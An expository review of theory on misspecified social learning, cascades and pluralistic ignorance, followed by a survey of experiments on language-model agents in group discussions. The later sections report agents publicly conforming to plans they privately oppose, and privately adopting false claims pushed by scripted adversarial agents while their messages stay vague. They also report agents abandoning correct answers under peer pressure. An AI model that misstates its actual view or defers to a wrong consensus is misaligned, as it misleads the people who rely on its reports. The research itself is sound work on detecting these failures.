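Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, prove that agents with mistaken models still almost surely learn the true state if all the models are close enough to correct. Their main setting has two possible states, and agents act one after another, seeing all earlier choices. Agents may be wrong about how reliable signals are, what others want, or how others interpret evidence. Bohren and Hauser also show that, apart from borderline cases, slightly changing a bias does not change which long-run outcomes are possible.

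The difference arises mainly because Bohren and Hauser assume that some agents, whom they call "autarkic", always act on their own signals and ignore everyone else, and that the other agents know such agents exist. Some choices therefore continue to depend directly on the truth, however confident the rest of the group becomes. Frick and colleagues trace the difference to this assumption, and *Strategic Observational Learning* (2022) gives the same explanation, that Bohren and Hauser's model has no decoupled learning.

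*Consensus and Disagreement* (2023) estimates how much protection these agents provide. If a fraction *q* of the agents act only on their own signals, the group's long-run error is roughly the size of the misperception divided by *q*. The lift example shows the same pattern. Suppose a fraction *q* of the robots run a new test of the lift each day and, on average, choose as they would if they knew its quality. The true quality is 0.9, and the robots overestimate the number of lift users by one percentage point, as before.

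| Robots that go by their own tests | What the rest come to believe |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.73 |
| 5% | 0.57 |
| 1% | 0 |

The two theorems are therefore compatible. With a fixed share of independent agents, a small enough error is harmless, but the error may have to be very small if few agents are independent. The number of possible states also matters, since two states are much easier to tell apart than a continuous range. But Frick and colleagues report that even with two states, agents who act in sequence can be badly misled by slight errors if nobody keeps acting on independent evidence.

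In Bohren and Hauser's framework, a naive agent overestimates the share of autarkic agents, who act only on their own private information, and so it counts copied choices as new evidence. A slight overestimate does no lasting harm, but a large one can make the group certain of the wrong state. Assuming that others copy more than they do can prevent beliefs from ever settling, because agents keep discounting choices that did contain new evidence.

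Their framework also allows agents to have different models, so two agents can watch the same choices and become certain of opposite conclusions. An agent that interprets its own signals correctly can still go wrong because it doesn't realise that others are biased, and this can do as much damage as having the bias.

### When underrating others helps the group

In a cascade, agents waste evidence by deferring to each other too soon. They would defer less if they believed each other's sensors were slightly less reliable, and this can make the group more accurate.

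In the two-corridor game, suppose each robot trusts its own sensor slightly more than another robot's, so that it follows its own sensor when it would otherwise toss a coin. Robot 2 loses nothing by this, since both corridors seemed equally likely to be clear. Its choice now always reveals its reading, so two robots that go the same way reveal two full readings. The group settles on the blocked corridor only if a pair of robots with wrong readings comes before a pair with right ones, which happens in 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09) of cases, or 16%. The group does even better if every robot needs a larger lead before it copies.

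| When a robot ignores its own sensor | Groups that settle on the blocked corridor |
|---|---|
| When one corridor leads by two, with a coin toss for ties | 25% |
| When one corridor leads by two, with its own sensor deciding ties | 16% |
| When one corridor leads by three | 7% |
| Never | None settle, and 30% of robots go the wrong way |

The improvement in the third row requires some robots to make less accurate choices. A robot whose sensor reads west after two others have gone east would be right 70% of the time if it followed them. It goes west instead and is right only 30% of the time, but its choice gives later robots another sensor reading to learn from. In the last row, no robot learns from the others.

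*The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for agents whose signals can be arbitrarily strong. Agents interpret their own signals correctly but may misjudge the quality of others'. The outcome depends on how quickly very strong signals become rare, which an exponent *α* measures. A higher *α* means that strong evidence is scarcer. If *α* is 2, signals that leave at most a 1% chance of one state are about 100 times rarer than signals that leave at most a 10% chance. Agents are condescending if the exponent they attribute to others' signals, *α̃*, is higher than the true *α*.

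| What agents believe about others' signals | What happens |
|---|---|
| They are better than they are (*α̃* < *α*) | The group can settle permanently on the wrong choice |
| They are slightly worse (*α* < *α̃* < *α* + 1) | The expected number of wrong choices is finite |
| They are much worse (*α̃* ≥ *α* + 1) | Agents keep switching and never settle |

Agents that judge each other correctly eventually settle on the right choice in this model. But if *α* is 1 or more, some groups take so long that the expected number of wrong choices is infinite. Mild condescension makes that number finite, because each agent's choice reveals more of its own evidence and a mistaken consensus breaks up sooner. Each agent would still do better by judging the others correctly, so only later agents benefit from its condescension.

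People may already err in this direction. Arieli and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Weizsäcker of 13 social learning experiments, in which participants gave too little weight to what others had done. The theorem offers designers limited guidance, though, because it concerns an unlimited sequence of agents and depends only on how rare extremely strong signals are, which a designer would find hard to measure. It also holds only if the agents' error stays within a certain range, and an error in the opposite direction does serious harm.

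### Sharing ways of reading evidence

So far, each agent has had a fixed model of what evidence means, but agents that talk to each other can also pass on interpretations. Blue could tell green that it thinks the short corridor is blocked, or that robots take the long corridor only when the short one is blocked. If green accepts the second statement, it will misread every low-battery robot it sees from then on, even if blue tells it nothing more.

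*Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) models agents that share both their beliefs about which hypothesis is true and their interpretations of each hypothesis. An agent's interpretation of a hypothesis is how likely it thinks each observation would be if that hypothesis were true.

1. It averages its interpretation with those of the agents it listens to for interpretations.
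2. It averages its belief with those of the agents it listens to for conclusions, who may be different agents.
3. It makes a new private observation and updates the averaged belief by Bayes' rule, using the averaged interpretation.

The averages are geometric and weight some agents more than others. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides prove that the agents' interpretations all converge to one, which lies closest to those of the most influential agents. Beliefs then converge on the hypothesis that best explains everyone's observations under this shared interpretation. Agents with more influence over interpretations therefore have more say in what counts as evidence for each hypothesis, while the observations of agents with more influence over beliefs count more.

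In the running example, two communities want to know whether a vaccine works. In each, 70% of people are vaccinated, and both communities see that vaccinated people make up 40% of severe cases. If the vaccine did nothing, that share would be 70%, so the vaccine works, preventing about 71% of severe disease. But the communities have different ideas of what an effective vaccine should look like.

| | Vaccinated share of severe cases if the vaccine works | Vaccinated share if it does not |
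|---|---|---|
| Community 1 expects | 30% | 70% |
| Community 2 expects | 5% | 80% |

Ten typical cases, four vaccinated and six unvaccinated, lead the two communities to opposite conclusions. For community 1, each unvaccinated case multiplies the odds that the vaccine works by 0.7/0.3, and each vaccinated case divides them by the same factor, which leaves odds of 5.4 to 1 that it works. For community 2, each unvaccinated case multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.2 = 4.75, but each vaccinated case divides them by 0.8/0.05 = 16, which leaves odds of 5.7 to 1 that the vaccine does not work. Community 2 expects a working vaccine to give near-perfect protection, so it treats good protection as evidence that the vaccine does not work.

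The table shows what both communities end up believing when one has 90% of the influence over beliefs and the other has 90% of the influence over interpretations.

| More influence over beliefs | More influence over interpretations | If they share only beliefs | If they also share interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community 1 | Community 2 | The vaccine works | It does not work |
| Community 2 | Community 1 | It does not work | The vaccine works |

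In the first row, sharing interpretations leads both communities to reject the truth, although nobody has passed on a false observation. Community 1 still has the most influence over beliefs, but it has adopted a standard that makes its own data look like evidence against the vaccine. In the second row, the same process corrects community 2's mistake.

If every agent starts with an interpretation that exactly fits its own data under the true hypothesis, sharing interpretations cannot help and may do harm. Suppose the vaccine works in both communities but prevents 57% of severe disease in one and 98% in the other, and each community expects a working vaccine to perform as it does there. No single standard fits both communities. If they share interpretations, with influence divided as in the first row, they settle on a demanding standard and conclude that the vaccine does not work. They would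 have learned the truth by sharing only their beliefs.

Confidence grows exponentially whether or not the shared interpretation is accurate, so it can't be used to detect a mistaken one. In another version of the example, a population that shared interpretations rejected the vaccine about ten times faster than one that shared only beliefs accepted it.

Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides assume that agents never check their interpretations against what they observe. This makes the mathematics tractable but rules out the most obvious correction. Community 2 expected vaccinated people to make up either 5% or 80% of severe cases, but kept seeing 40%. An agent that noticed that neither hypothesis predicted the data might begin to doubt its standard.

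### How far these results fit language-model agents

None of these theorems is about language models. They all assume that agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, or something close to it. In tests by Muchovej and colleagues, GPT-4o's inferences about people did not agree with its own predictions, so there is little reason to expect language-model agents to converge to the exact values in the theorems. The theorems also assume unlimited time or unlimited agents, while most groups of language-model agents are small and stop when a task is finished. The lift robots needed 54 rounds to lose all confidence in the lift, but a cascade can start with the third agent, so it is a more immediate risk.

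Another assumption is that agents see choices but not reasons or results. Language-model agents often see reasons or results too, which could help them. If an agent writes "I went east because the last two did", and this explanation is accurate, the others know not to count its choice as new evidence. If an agent's code fails to run, the failure is evidence that doesn't depend on other agents' beliefs, much like a robot's own test of the lift. But agents can repeat a claim without saying where it came from, which leaves the others with the same problem as the robots.

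The assumption that everyone has the same wrong model of everyone else may suit language-model agents better than it suits people. Agents that run on the same underlying model are likely to misjudge each other in similar ways, so their errors may not cancel out. They are also likely to misread the same document in the same way. The cascade calculation assumes that private signals are independent, so when agents share these misreadings, their agreement is even weaker evidence than the calculation implies. If robot 2's sensor always made the same mistakes as robot 1's, seeing both go east would leave the odds at 2.33 to 1 instead of 3.05 to 1.

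A later section uses experiments on debates between language-model agents to examine whether they count copies as evidence. The theorems suggest that such experiments should measure how an agent's confidence changes as more agents repeat a finding or report separate ones. An agent that has learned to discount repeated claims should be about as confident after ten agents repeat one finding as after two, and much more confident after ten agents report separate findings.

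## False beliefs about what the rest of the group privately thinks

A robot that copies others in an information cascade usually ends up agreeing with them. But agents can also go along with a group while privately disagreeing. Pluralistic ignorance sustains itself because this behaviour misleads anyone who takes it as evidence of what the agents think, including other agents who also go along but privately disagree.

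Suppose the hospital introduces a rule that robots must always take the long corridor. Each morning, ten robots can object to the rule on a shared channel. Eight privately think it wastes time, but a robot speaks up only if it thinks more than half of the others agree. At first, each robot gives every other robot a 50% chance of privately objecting, so nobody speaks. Each also assumes that a robot with an objection would voice it on half of mornings.

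By Bayes' rule, one silent morning lowers a robot's estimate of the chance that another robot objects from 50% to 33%. A second lowers it to 20%, and a third to 11%. But the silence contains no information, because robots with an objection would keep quiet anyway. Each robot's own silence misleads the other nine in the same way.

Each of the eight robots had a good reason to doubt its inference, because it had kept quiet about its own objection and the others might have been doing the same. People overlook this possibility too. A student writing on Princeton University's website describes how new students attribute their own behaviour to a wish not to stand out, but take the same behaviour in others as proof that those students fit in. Egocentric projection, which caused errors described in earlier sections, would have helped the robots. If one of the eight had assumed that everyone shared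 its view, it would have been right about seven of the other nine.

### Evidence from people

The best-known evidence comes from surveys of Princeton undergraduates about drinking, which the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published in 1993. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that simulate participants in psychology studies, describes three of them. In the first, 132 students rated on an 11-point scale how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable the average student was. In the second, 242 students also rated their friends, and the researchers varied whether students rated themselves or others first. The third asked 94 students about a ban on beer kegs. In all three, students thought others were more comfortable with drinking, or closer to the norm, than they were. This misperception was associated with less willingness to act and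 a stronger sense of alienation.

Students can't on average be less comfortable than the average student, so either they misjudged each other or they misreported their own views. The Society Pages, a sociology website, raises the second possibility about another survey, in which 21.1% of students reported drinking 10 to 29 times in the previous month, but students thought over half of their peers drank that often. If students under-report their own drinking, their view of others may be more accurate than it looks.

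An experiment in Saudi Arabia provides stronger evidence because the researchers corrected people's beliefs and then observed what they did. A Saudi woman needed the approval of a male guardian, usually her husband or father, to take a job, and fewer than 15% of women were in the labour market in 2017. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that the vast majority of young married men privately supported women working outside the home but substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed. *Understanding Cultural Constraints to Female Labor Force* (2021) puts their support at 87%. A summary by the research centre J-PAL, *The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation*, gives the sample as 500 men.

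The researchers told a random selection of the men how much support there really was, which made them more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, even though signing up had a cost. According to the 2018 working-paper version, their wives were also more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home four months later. Because the researchers chose at random whom to inform, other differences between the men are unlikely to explain the result, and at least some of the men had been holding back because they misjudged each other's views.

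### When the loop sustains itself

Sometimes people speak up, and others may follow. *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance* (Lütz and Wardil, 2024) models when this ends the silence, using the example of a difficult lecture after which nobody asks a question. In the model, half of 484 people start out wanting to ask one. The model repeatedly draws a group of 20 and runs through three steps.

1. Everyone begins silent.
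2. One at a time, in random order, each person either acts on their own wish or imitates the group. The probability of imitating is *p*. Someone who imitates speaks with probability (*n*/20) to the power 1 − *γ*, where *n* is how many people have spoken so far, and otherwise stays silent.
3. Each person may then adopt as their own wish whatever they just did.

The parameter *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much influence the first few speakers have. Once one person has spoken, the next person who imitates will also speak 22% of the time if *γ* is 0.5, and 74% of the time if it is 0.9. Until someone has spoken, imitators always stay silent, so the first question has to come from someone who acts on their own wish.

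If early speakers have little influence, people gradually lose the wish to ask a question, until nobody has it. The same happens if *p* is too high, around 0.8 in one of the cases that Lütz and Wardil analyse, because hardly anyone then acts on their own wish. Otherwise, the wish survives. With influential early speakers and very little imitation, the share of people who have it rises to about 85%. Most of them speak before the meeting ends, but the next group starts out silent, so its members again have the impression that they are alone in wanting to ask.

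The false belief can therefore disappear without anyone correcting it. If people who privately disagree with a norm come to accept it, their belief that others accept it becomes true. *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022), which presents another model of pluralistic ignorance, recounts a further study by Prentice and Miller in which something like this happened at Princeton. In September, most students privately opposed heavy drinking but thought their peers favoured it. By December, the men had tended to move their own attitudes towards those they attributed to their peers.

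Lütz and Wardil's model is better at explaining how silence persists than at explaining misperception. Its agents don't estimate what others want. Lütz and Wardil count every agent who wants to ask a question as pluralistically ignorant because the group around them starts out silent. In the hospital example, by contrast, the robots' estimates determine whether they speak, so telling them the true number of objectors would end the silence at once.

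### How ambiguous comments mislead language-model agents

Language-model agents often read each other's comments before making a joint decision, so they could form the same kind of false belief. To measure this, *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) introduces PHANTOM-BENCH, a benchmark of 480 cases about financial compliance, content moderation, hiring, medical privacy and workplace safety. Four agents running on the same model each decide whether to approve the case, block it or send it for further review.

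In one case, a bank's new client wants to transfer $5 million through several newly created anonymous wallets. The paperwork is complete, but the client's explanation is vague. The bank's rules require further review of such transfers, so the right decision is to send it for review. Each case also has a "phantom target", a plausible but wrong decision, which here is to approve the transfer.

The agents decided under five conditions.

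| Condition | What each agent saw besides the case |
|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing |
| Neutral comments | Comments that favoured no decision |
| Ambiguous comments | Comments that hinted at the phantom target without stating a decision or a vote |
| Majority vote | A statement that most other agents supported the phantom target |
| Disclosure | The ambiguous comments and the other agents' decisions from the first condition |

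For the transfer, one ambiguous comment was that the client had supplied all the required documents, and another was that more digging probably wouldn't clarify the explanation for it. After reading such comments, each agent gave its own decision and estimated what the other agents privately believed. The researchers counted the estimate as wrong if it differed from what most of the other three had decided alone. The table gives percentages, and its first five columns show how often agents chose correctly.

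| Model | Alone | Neutral comments | Ambiguous comments | Majority vote | Disclosure | Wrong estimates of others' private view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7 | 74.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 78.7 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 57.2 | 59.8 | 34.6 | 56.1 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3 | 79.8 | 62.2 | 70.0 | 78.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6 | 75.2 | 61.2 | 65.5 | 78.2 | 77.1 |
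| Mistral Nemo 12B | 63.7 | 68.0 | 47.0 | 33.1 | 62.0 | 60.8 |
| Phi-4 | 76.0 | 79.2 | 59.3 | 62.1 | 75.3 | 70.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80.1 | 81.1 | 57.9 | 63.4 | 80.4 | 64.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 73.1 | 77.1 | 42.1 | 49.0 | 72.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.0 | 72.8 | 29.2 | 26.1 | 77.1 | 55.6 |

Ambiguous comments reduced every model's accuracy, by between 12.7 and 47.8 percentage points. In 9.8% to 47.3% of cases, depending on the model, at least three of the four agents chose correctly alone, but at most one did after reading the comments. For example, all four Qwen 2.5 32B agents chose to send one content moderation case for review when deciding alone. After reading the comments, all four approved it, and each estimated that the others privately wanted to approve it.

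Neutral comments hurt most models' performance much less, so extra text alone doesn't explain the drop. Llama, however, did slightly worse after neutral comments than after ambiguous ones, so its errors may have little to do with what the comments implied about the group.

The estimates of others' private views were wrong 56% to 77% of the time. Guessing at random among the three options would be wrong 67% of the time, so several models did worse than chance. But the comments were scripted by the researchers rather than written by the agents whose private decisions counted as the right answer. An agent that correctly read the comments as leaning towards approval would therefore be marked wrong, because the comments did not represent those decisions. Since all four agents ran on the same model, each would probably have done better by ignoring the comments and assuming that the others had decided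 as it would have alone.

It is also unclear whether the false estimates caused the bad decisions. Sheshanarayana and colleagues caution that their totals don't show whether the two errors occurred together in individual cases, or whether one led to the other. The model with the fewest wrong estimates, Qwen 2.5 7B, had by far the largest drop in accuracy. The comments also contained arguments, which could have persuaded an agent that never considered what the others thought. This would help explain why six of the nine models did worse after ambiguous comments than after a plain statement that the majority supported the wrong decision.

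Disclosing the private decisions brought eight of the nine models back to within two points of the accuracy they had when deciding alone. Among agents that had been right alone but wrong after reading the comments, 62% to 100% returned to the right decision, depending on the model. Llama had the lowest rate, and its overall accuracy fell further after disclosure. Sheshanarayana and colleagues point out that disclosure also gives agents their peers' answers to the task, which were mostly right. An agent that copied the majority answer would have done about as well without changing its beliefs about the group. A later section discusses whether to build disclosure into multi-agent systems.

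### When agents are told to disagree in private

Experiments with scripted comments leave out how agents' own behaviour misleads other agents. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) included this by letting 20 agents discuss a rule or norm with each other. The experiment covered eight models and 100 scenarios, such as a neighbourhood association's plan to phase out petrol leaf blowers. The prompts told 16 agents that they privately opposed the plan and four that they supported it.

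The agents first gave their private opinions, which confirmed that they had taken on the assigned view. They then held two rounds of discussion, with eight randomly chosen speakers in each. An agent with a private objection counted as conforming if its public statements were classified as supportive or neutral based on keywords. Average conformity ranged from 64% for GPT-4o mini to 94% for Kimi K2.7. Conformity was highest in scenarios about personal relationships (96%) and lowest in those about politics (78%). Whether the norm came from a few peers or from someone in charge made little difference.

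Counting neutral statements as conformity is lenient, since an agent that only hedges has not endorsed anything. But the keyword method seems to have underestimated conformity, at least for GPT-4o mini. When people classified that model's statements in 100 scenarios, they found a conformity rate of 70%, compared with 58% by keywords.

A larger problem is that the prompts called for much of the behaviour. Besides giving each opposing agent its private view, the prompt described why the others seemed to support the plan and told the agent to share its thoughts while fitting in. YS therefore repeated the experiment without these two cues. The table gives the average conformity for the eight models and the results for the models with the largest increase and the largest decrease.

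| What the prompt included | All eight models | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 85% | 92% | 79% |
| Only the instruction to fit in | 82% | 75% | 97% |
| Only the description of others' support | 73% | 55% | 90% |
| Neither cue | 72% | 52% | 89% |

Even without either cue, conformity ranged from 52% to 92%, so these cues can't explain most of it. YS concludes that conformity emerges from the interaction rather than from instructions. This goes too far, because the prompts still described who endorsed the plan and where the discussion took place. The scenario about leaf blowers, for instance, stated that objecting could look like opposing environmental protection. Four agents also had instructions to express support. A language model might stay quiet simply because it expects a person in that situation to do so. That would still matter for simulations of people,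 the paper's main concern, but it is weaker evidence about agents that have reached their own view of a task.

After the discussion, YS also asked agents from three of the models to estimate privately what share of the group opposed the plan. The true figure was 80%. GPT-4o mini's average estimate was 66%, and GPT-4o's was 49%. For Kimi, YS reports an average of 42% but also reports that almost none of the estimates were below 50%, and both can't be right. For this test, YS does not report removing the description of others' support, so that description may have contributed to the low estimates.

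YS then had one agent openly state that it had serious concerns and ask whether it was the only one. In six of the eight models, conformity fell by less than 10 percentage points over the next two rounds. Public opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of scenarios for GPT-4o, and in at most 26% for each of the other seven models. YS calls such a rise a cascade, but it is not an information cascade, because these agents are revealing their private views.

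YS tried stronger messages with four of the models. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which opposition rose by more than 30 points.

| What the dissenting agent said | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Kimi K2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It had concerns, and asked whether it was alone | 14 | 48 | 9 | 0 |
| Several people had told it in private that they shared its concerns | 10 | 64 | 47 | 0 |
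| An anonymous poll had found that 80% of the group opposed the plan | 8 | 25 | 36 | 0 |

Telling agents the true poll result worked less well than hinting that a few others agreed. This seems to conflict with PHANTOM-BENCH, where disclosing private decisions helped almost every model. One possible reason is that the PHANTOM-BENCH prompts presented the decisions as true, while here the agents' only evidence for the poll was another agent's claim. The agents were also still under an instruction to fit in, even after learning the true numbers.

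YS argues that simulated societies will make norms look more stable than they are, because a single dissenter has sometimes set off rapid change among people. This may be right, but no human groups took part in the same discussions, so there is no comparable figure for how often a single dissenter would succeed among people.

### Beliefs that agents hold but do not voice

In pluralistic ignorance, people seem to accept a view more than they do. *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse in AI agents, which accepted a false claim more often than their messages suggested. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and none, one or three of them kept arguing for the same false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked each of the other agents for its answer, and a language model judged whether that agent's public message endorsed the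 false claim, rejected it, hedged or ignored it.

Across six models, only 0.6% of the ordinary agents ended up with the false answer when nobody argued for it. One adversarial agent raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. With three adversarial agents present, the ordinary agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Someone who read only the public discussion would greatly underestimate how many agents had changed their minds.

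In one discussion about where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born, three adversarial agents said Orchies instead of Amsterdam. An agent called Grace had already privately accepted Orchies, but in the chat she only remarked on how many of the others had come across Amsterdam and asked about the discrepancy. This would have looked like doubt to the other agents.

Agents that still knew the right answer could be just as quiet. They publicly rejected the false claim in 61.9% of their turns. In the rest they mostly hedged or ignored it, which deprived the others of evidence that anyone disagreed. Among agents that held the true answer before a round, 39.7% of those that publicly endorsed the false one had privately adopted it by the end, compared with 2.3% of those that corrected it. This resembles the step in Lütz and Wardil's model in which people come to want what they have just done.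 But agents that were already wavering may have been more likely to endorse the claim, so the comparison doesn't show that endorsing it changed their minds.

The original question asked agents to draw on the discussion as well as their own knowledge, so their private answers could have been summaries of the discussion. But when Huang and colleagues asked specifically for the agent's own view, 86.4% of the false answers stayed the same. The public figures are less certain because a judge can easily miss an implicit endorsement, and such misses would make the gap look larger than it is.

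YS and Huang and colleagues probably reached opposite results because they set up private views differently. YS assigned opinions in the prompt and gave agents a social reason to hide them. Huang and colleagues asked about facts, gave agents no particular reason to conform, and exposed them to a few persistent speakers who could persuade them. In both experiments, public messages poorly predicted what agents would say in private.

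A private answer is still something an agent writes in response to a question. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for traces of disagreement in the model's internal activity. They used questions that require an unstated intermediate fact, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer "Madrid", a model must first identify the country as Spain. Three scripted agents then all give the same wrong answer, such as "Rome". Ni and Zou examined whether the model's activity still represents Spain if it switches to "Rome".

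Ni and Zou used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a model's internal activity is preparing it to say, whether or not it says them. Their score was how often the intermediate fact appeared among the top 100 words, minus how often an unrelated fact did. A score of 0 means that the model represented the intermediate fact no more often than the unrelated one. They repeated the test with the agent's own first answer hidden.

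| Model | Switched to the wrong answer | Score after switching | Switched, with first answer hidden | Score after switching, with first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Three of the models clearly still represented the original fact after they switched, and all four did when their first answer was hidden. In that case they could not have copied the fact from their first answer, so they must have worked it out again from the question while giving an answer that contradicted it. Most of this evidence comes from questions about people's birthplaces and universities, because agents rarely gave in on questions about capitals.

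Ni and Zou stress that a model can represent a fact without believing it. They also tested whether the represented fact could still affect the answer by artificially strengthening the activity associated with it. This restored the original answer in up to 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated fact. It had no effect in the other two models. A low score is also hard to interpret. In three of the models, the score fell almost to zero when a coordinator ordered agents to give a particular answer, without any attempt to persuade them.

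Reading agents' internal activity did not improve group decisions either. Ni and Zou let three copies of each of four models debate freely, then compared a majority vote on the agents' stated answers with one on the answers their internal activity favoured. After the first exchange, the vote on stated answers was at least as accurate for all four models.

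## How messages and repeated agreement spread errors between language-model agents

A mistake about another agent's mind can spread further when agents send messages than when they don't, because the receiver often can't tell how sure the sender was or what the sender based the claim on. Suppose the hospital's robots run on language models and share a written log. Blue sees red turn into the long corridor. By the earlier calculation, blue should infer about a 28% chance that red believes the short corridor is blocked. If red is right 90% of the time when it believes a corridor is blocked, and wrong 2% of the time when it believes one is clear, the chance that the short corridor is actually blocked is about 26%. The log then grows as follows.

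| Who writes | What the entry says | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Red thinks the short corridor is blocked | Blue guessed this from a single turn, and the guess was probably wrong |
| Green | Red reports that the short corridor is blocked | Red never reported anything |
| The dispatcher | Short corridor blocked | Who said so |
| Red | Avoiding the short corridor, which is blocked | Red learned this from the log |

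The first entry loses the uncertainty, the second presents an inference as a report, and the third omits the source. By the fourth, red believes that the corridor is blocked, so blue's mistaken attribution of that belief to red has become true. The chain began with a low battery, but if blue now asks red what it believes, red will confirm blue's guess.

*Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which agents misled each other. Three agents, Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, searched five connected rooms for bombs and defused them. Each agent saw only its own room and its teammates' locations, and learned what the others had done only from their messages. Agents sometimes announced moves that they then could not make. Alpha, for example, told the team it was moving to Room 8, which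 it could not reach. The researchers then asked Alpha whether Charlie was aware that Alpha knew what was in Room 8.

A good answer would say that Alpha does not know what is in the room, that Charlie may think Alpha knows because of the message, and that Charlie could work out from Alpha's location that Alpha never reached the room. GPT-4 typically gave only part of this answer. It said that Charlie might assume Alpha would eventually learn the contents, but left out that Alpha had not reached the room.

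GPT-4 correctly answered 60% of questions about what a teammate knew and 64% of questions about what a teammate thought GPT-4 knew. When each agent also kept a written summary of its own beliefs, these figures rose to 80% and 69%, and the team finished in 12 rounds instead of 28. Written memory helped these agents, but it can also preserve a guess as a fact. The experiment had only three trials per condition, and human annotators inferred Charlie's false belief from the full record.

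### Separating peers' influence from a second look

An agent that changes its answer after reading other agents' messages may have done so only because someone asked it again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o separately answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. On about 1,000 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions, always starting from its first answer. In the first condition it saw nothing from the other copies, in the second it saw only their answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

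A raw count of changed answers is a poor measure of conformity because copies often change their answers without seeing anything from the others, and the rate varies greatly between models. This happened in 37% of cases, with rates ranging from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. Hao and colleagues therefore count a change as conformity only if the copy kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but switched to a peer's answer when it saw what the peers had chosen. Copies switched in this way in 29% of the cases where they had kept their answers alone. Only 39% of all the changes copies made after seeing their peers' answers met this test.

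Adopting a peer's answer was not always harmful.

| When the copy adopted a peer's answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the peers' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only after also seeing their reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 |

About half of the copies that started with a wrong answer and kept it when they reconsidered alone had no peer with the right answer. When a peer did have the right answer, copies were 8 to 9 percentage points more likely to adopt it than to abandon a right answer of their own, after adjusting for how many peers supported the copy's first answer.

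Reading each other's reasoning still didn't make the copies' majority vote more accurate than reconsidering alone. The vote was right 76.2% of the time on their first answers and 77.35% of the time after they reconsidered, with or without reading each other's reasoning. Reading the reasoning used 57% more text. It corrected the vote on 107 questions and spoiled it on another 107, compared with reconsidering alone.

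### Why agreement after a debate is weak evidence

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control for longer debates. Three copies of a small open model answered each question separately, then revised their answers over three rounds in which each copy read the others' latest responses. In the control condition, called reflection, the copies revised for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. Any difference between the conditions therefore comes from communication, not extra computation. The table gives percentages of questions for two of the three models.

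| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right on first answers | 88.0 | 77.3 |
| Majority right after debate | 89.2 | 77.8 |
| All three agree on a wrong answer after reflection | 6.6 | 11.8 |
| All three agree on a wrong answer after debate | 9.8 | 19.2 |

For the third model, Gemma-4-E4B, debate raised accuracy by 1.2 points compared with the first vote, but it also raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.6 points compared with reflection. Llama's gain in accuracy is too small to distinguish from chance.

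The paper's introduction describes the first vote as using equal computation, but that vote counts only the copies' first answers, before the three extra rounds. Reflection is the fairer comparison. Compared with reflection, the gain in accuracy is inconclusive for Qwen and Gemma. Llama gained more, mainly because reflection had made its answers worse. The increase in unanimous wrong answers was more consistent, appearing in all three models.

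Debate mostly spread the initial majority's answer. Groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous settled on that answer 73–83% of the time. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups unanimously adopted its answer 76% of the time after debate, compared with 54% and 43%, respectively, after reflection.

To show how much independence the agents lose, Batra and colleagues calculate how many independent voters three agents are worth:

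*n* = 3 / (1 + 2*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the agents' correctness. If their errors are independent, *ρ* is 0 and they count as three voters. If *ρ* is 0.9, they count as 1.07 voters. On questions where the copies had first disagreed, they counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection.

An observer that treats three matching answers as three confirmations assumes that the third agent has evidence of its own, when that agent may have adopted what the first two said. An observer makes the same higher-order error in an information cascade when it counts copied choices as independent evidence.

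Dependence between agents' answers isn't always harmful. If two agents with the right answer persuade a third, the group becomes more accurate even though its members' answers become less independent. The answers agents gave before reading each other's messages are better evidence of what is correct than their agreement afterward, though copies of one model are not fully independent even then.

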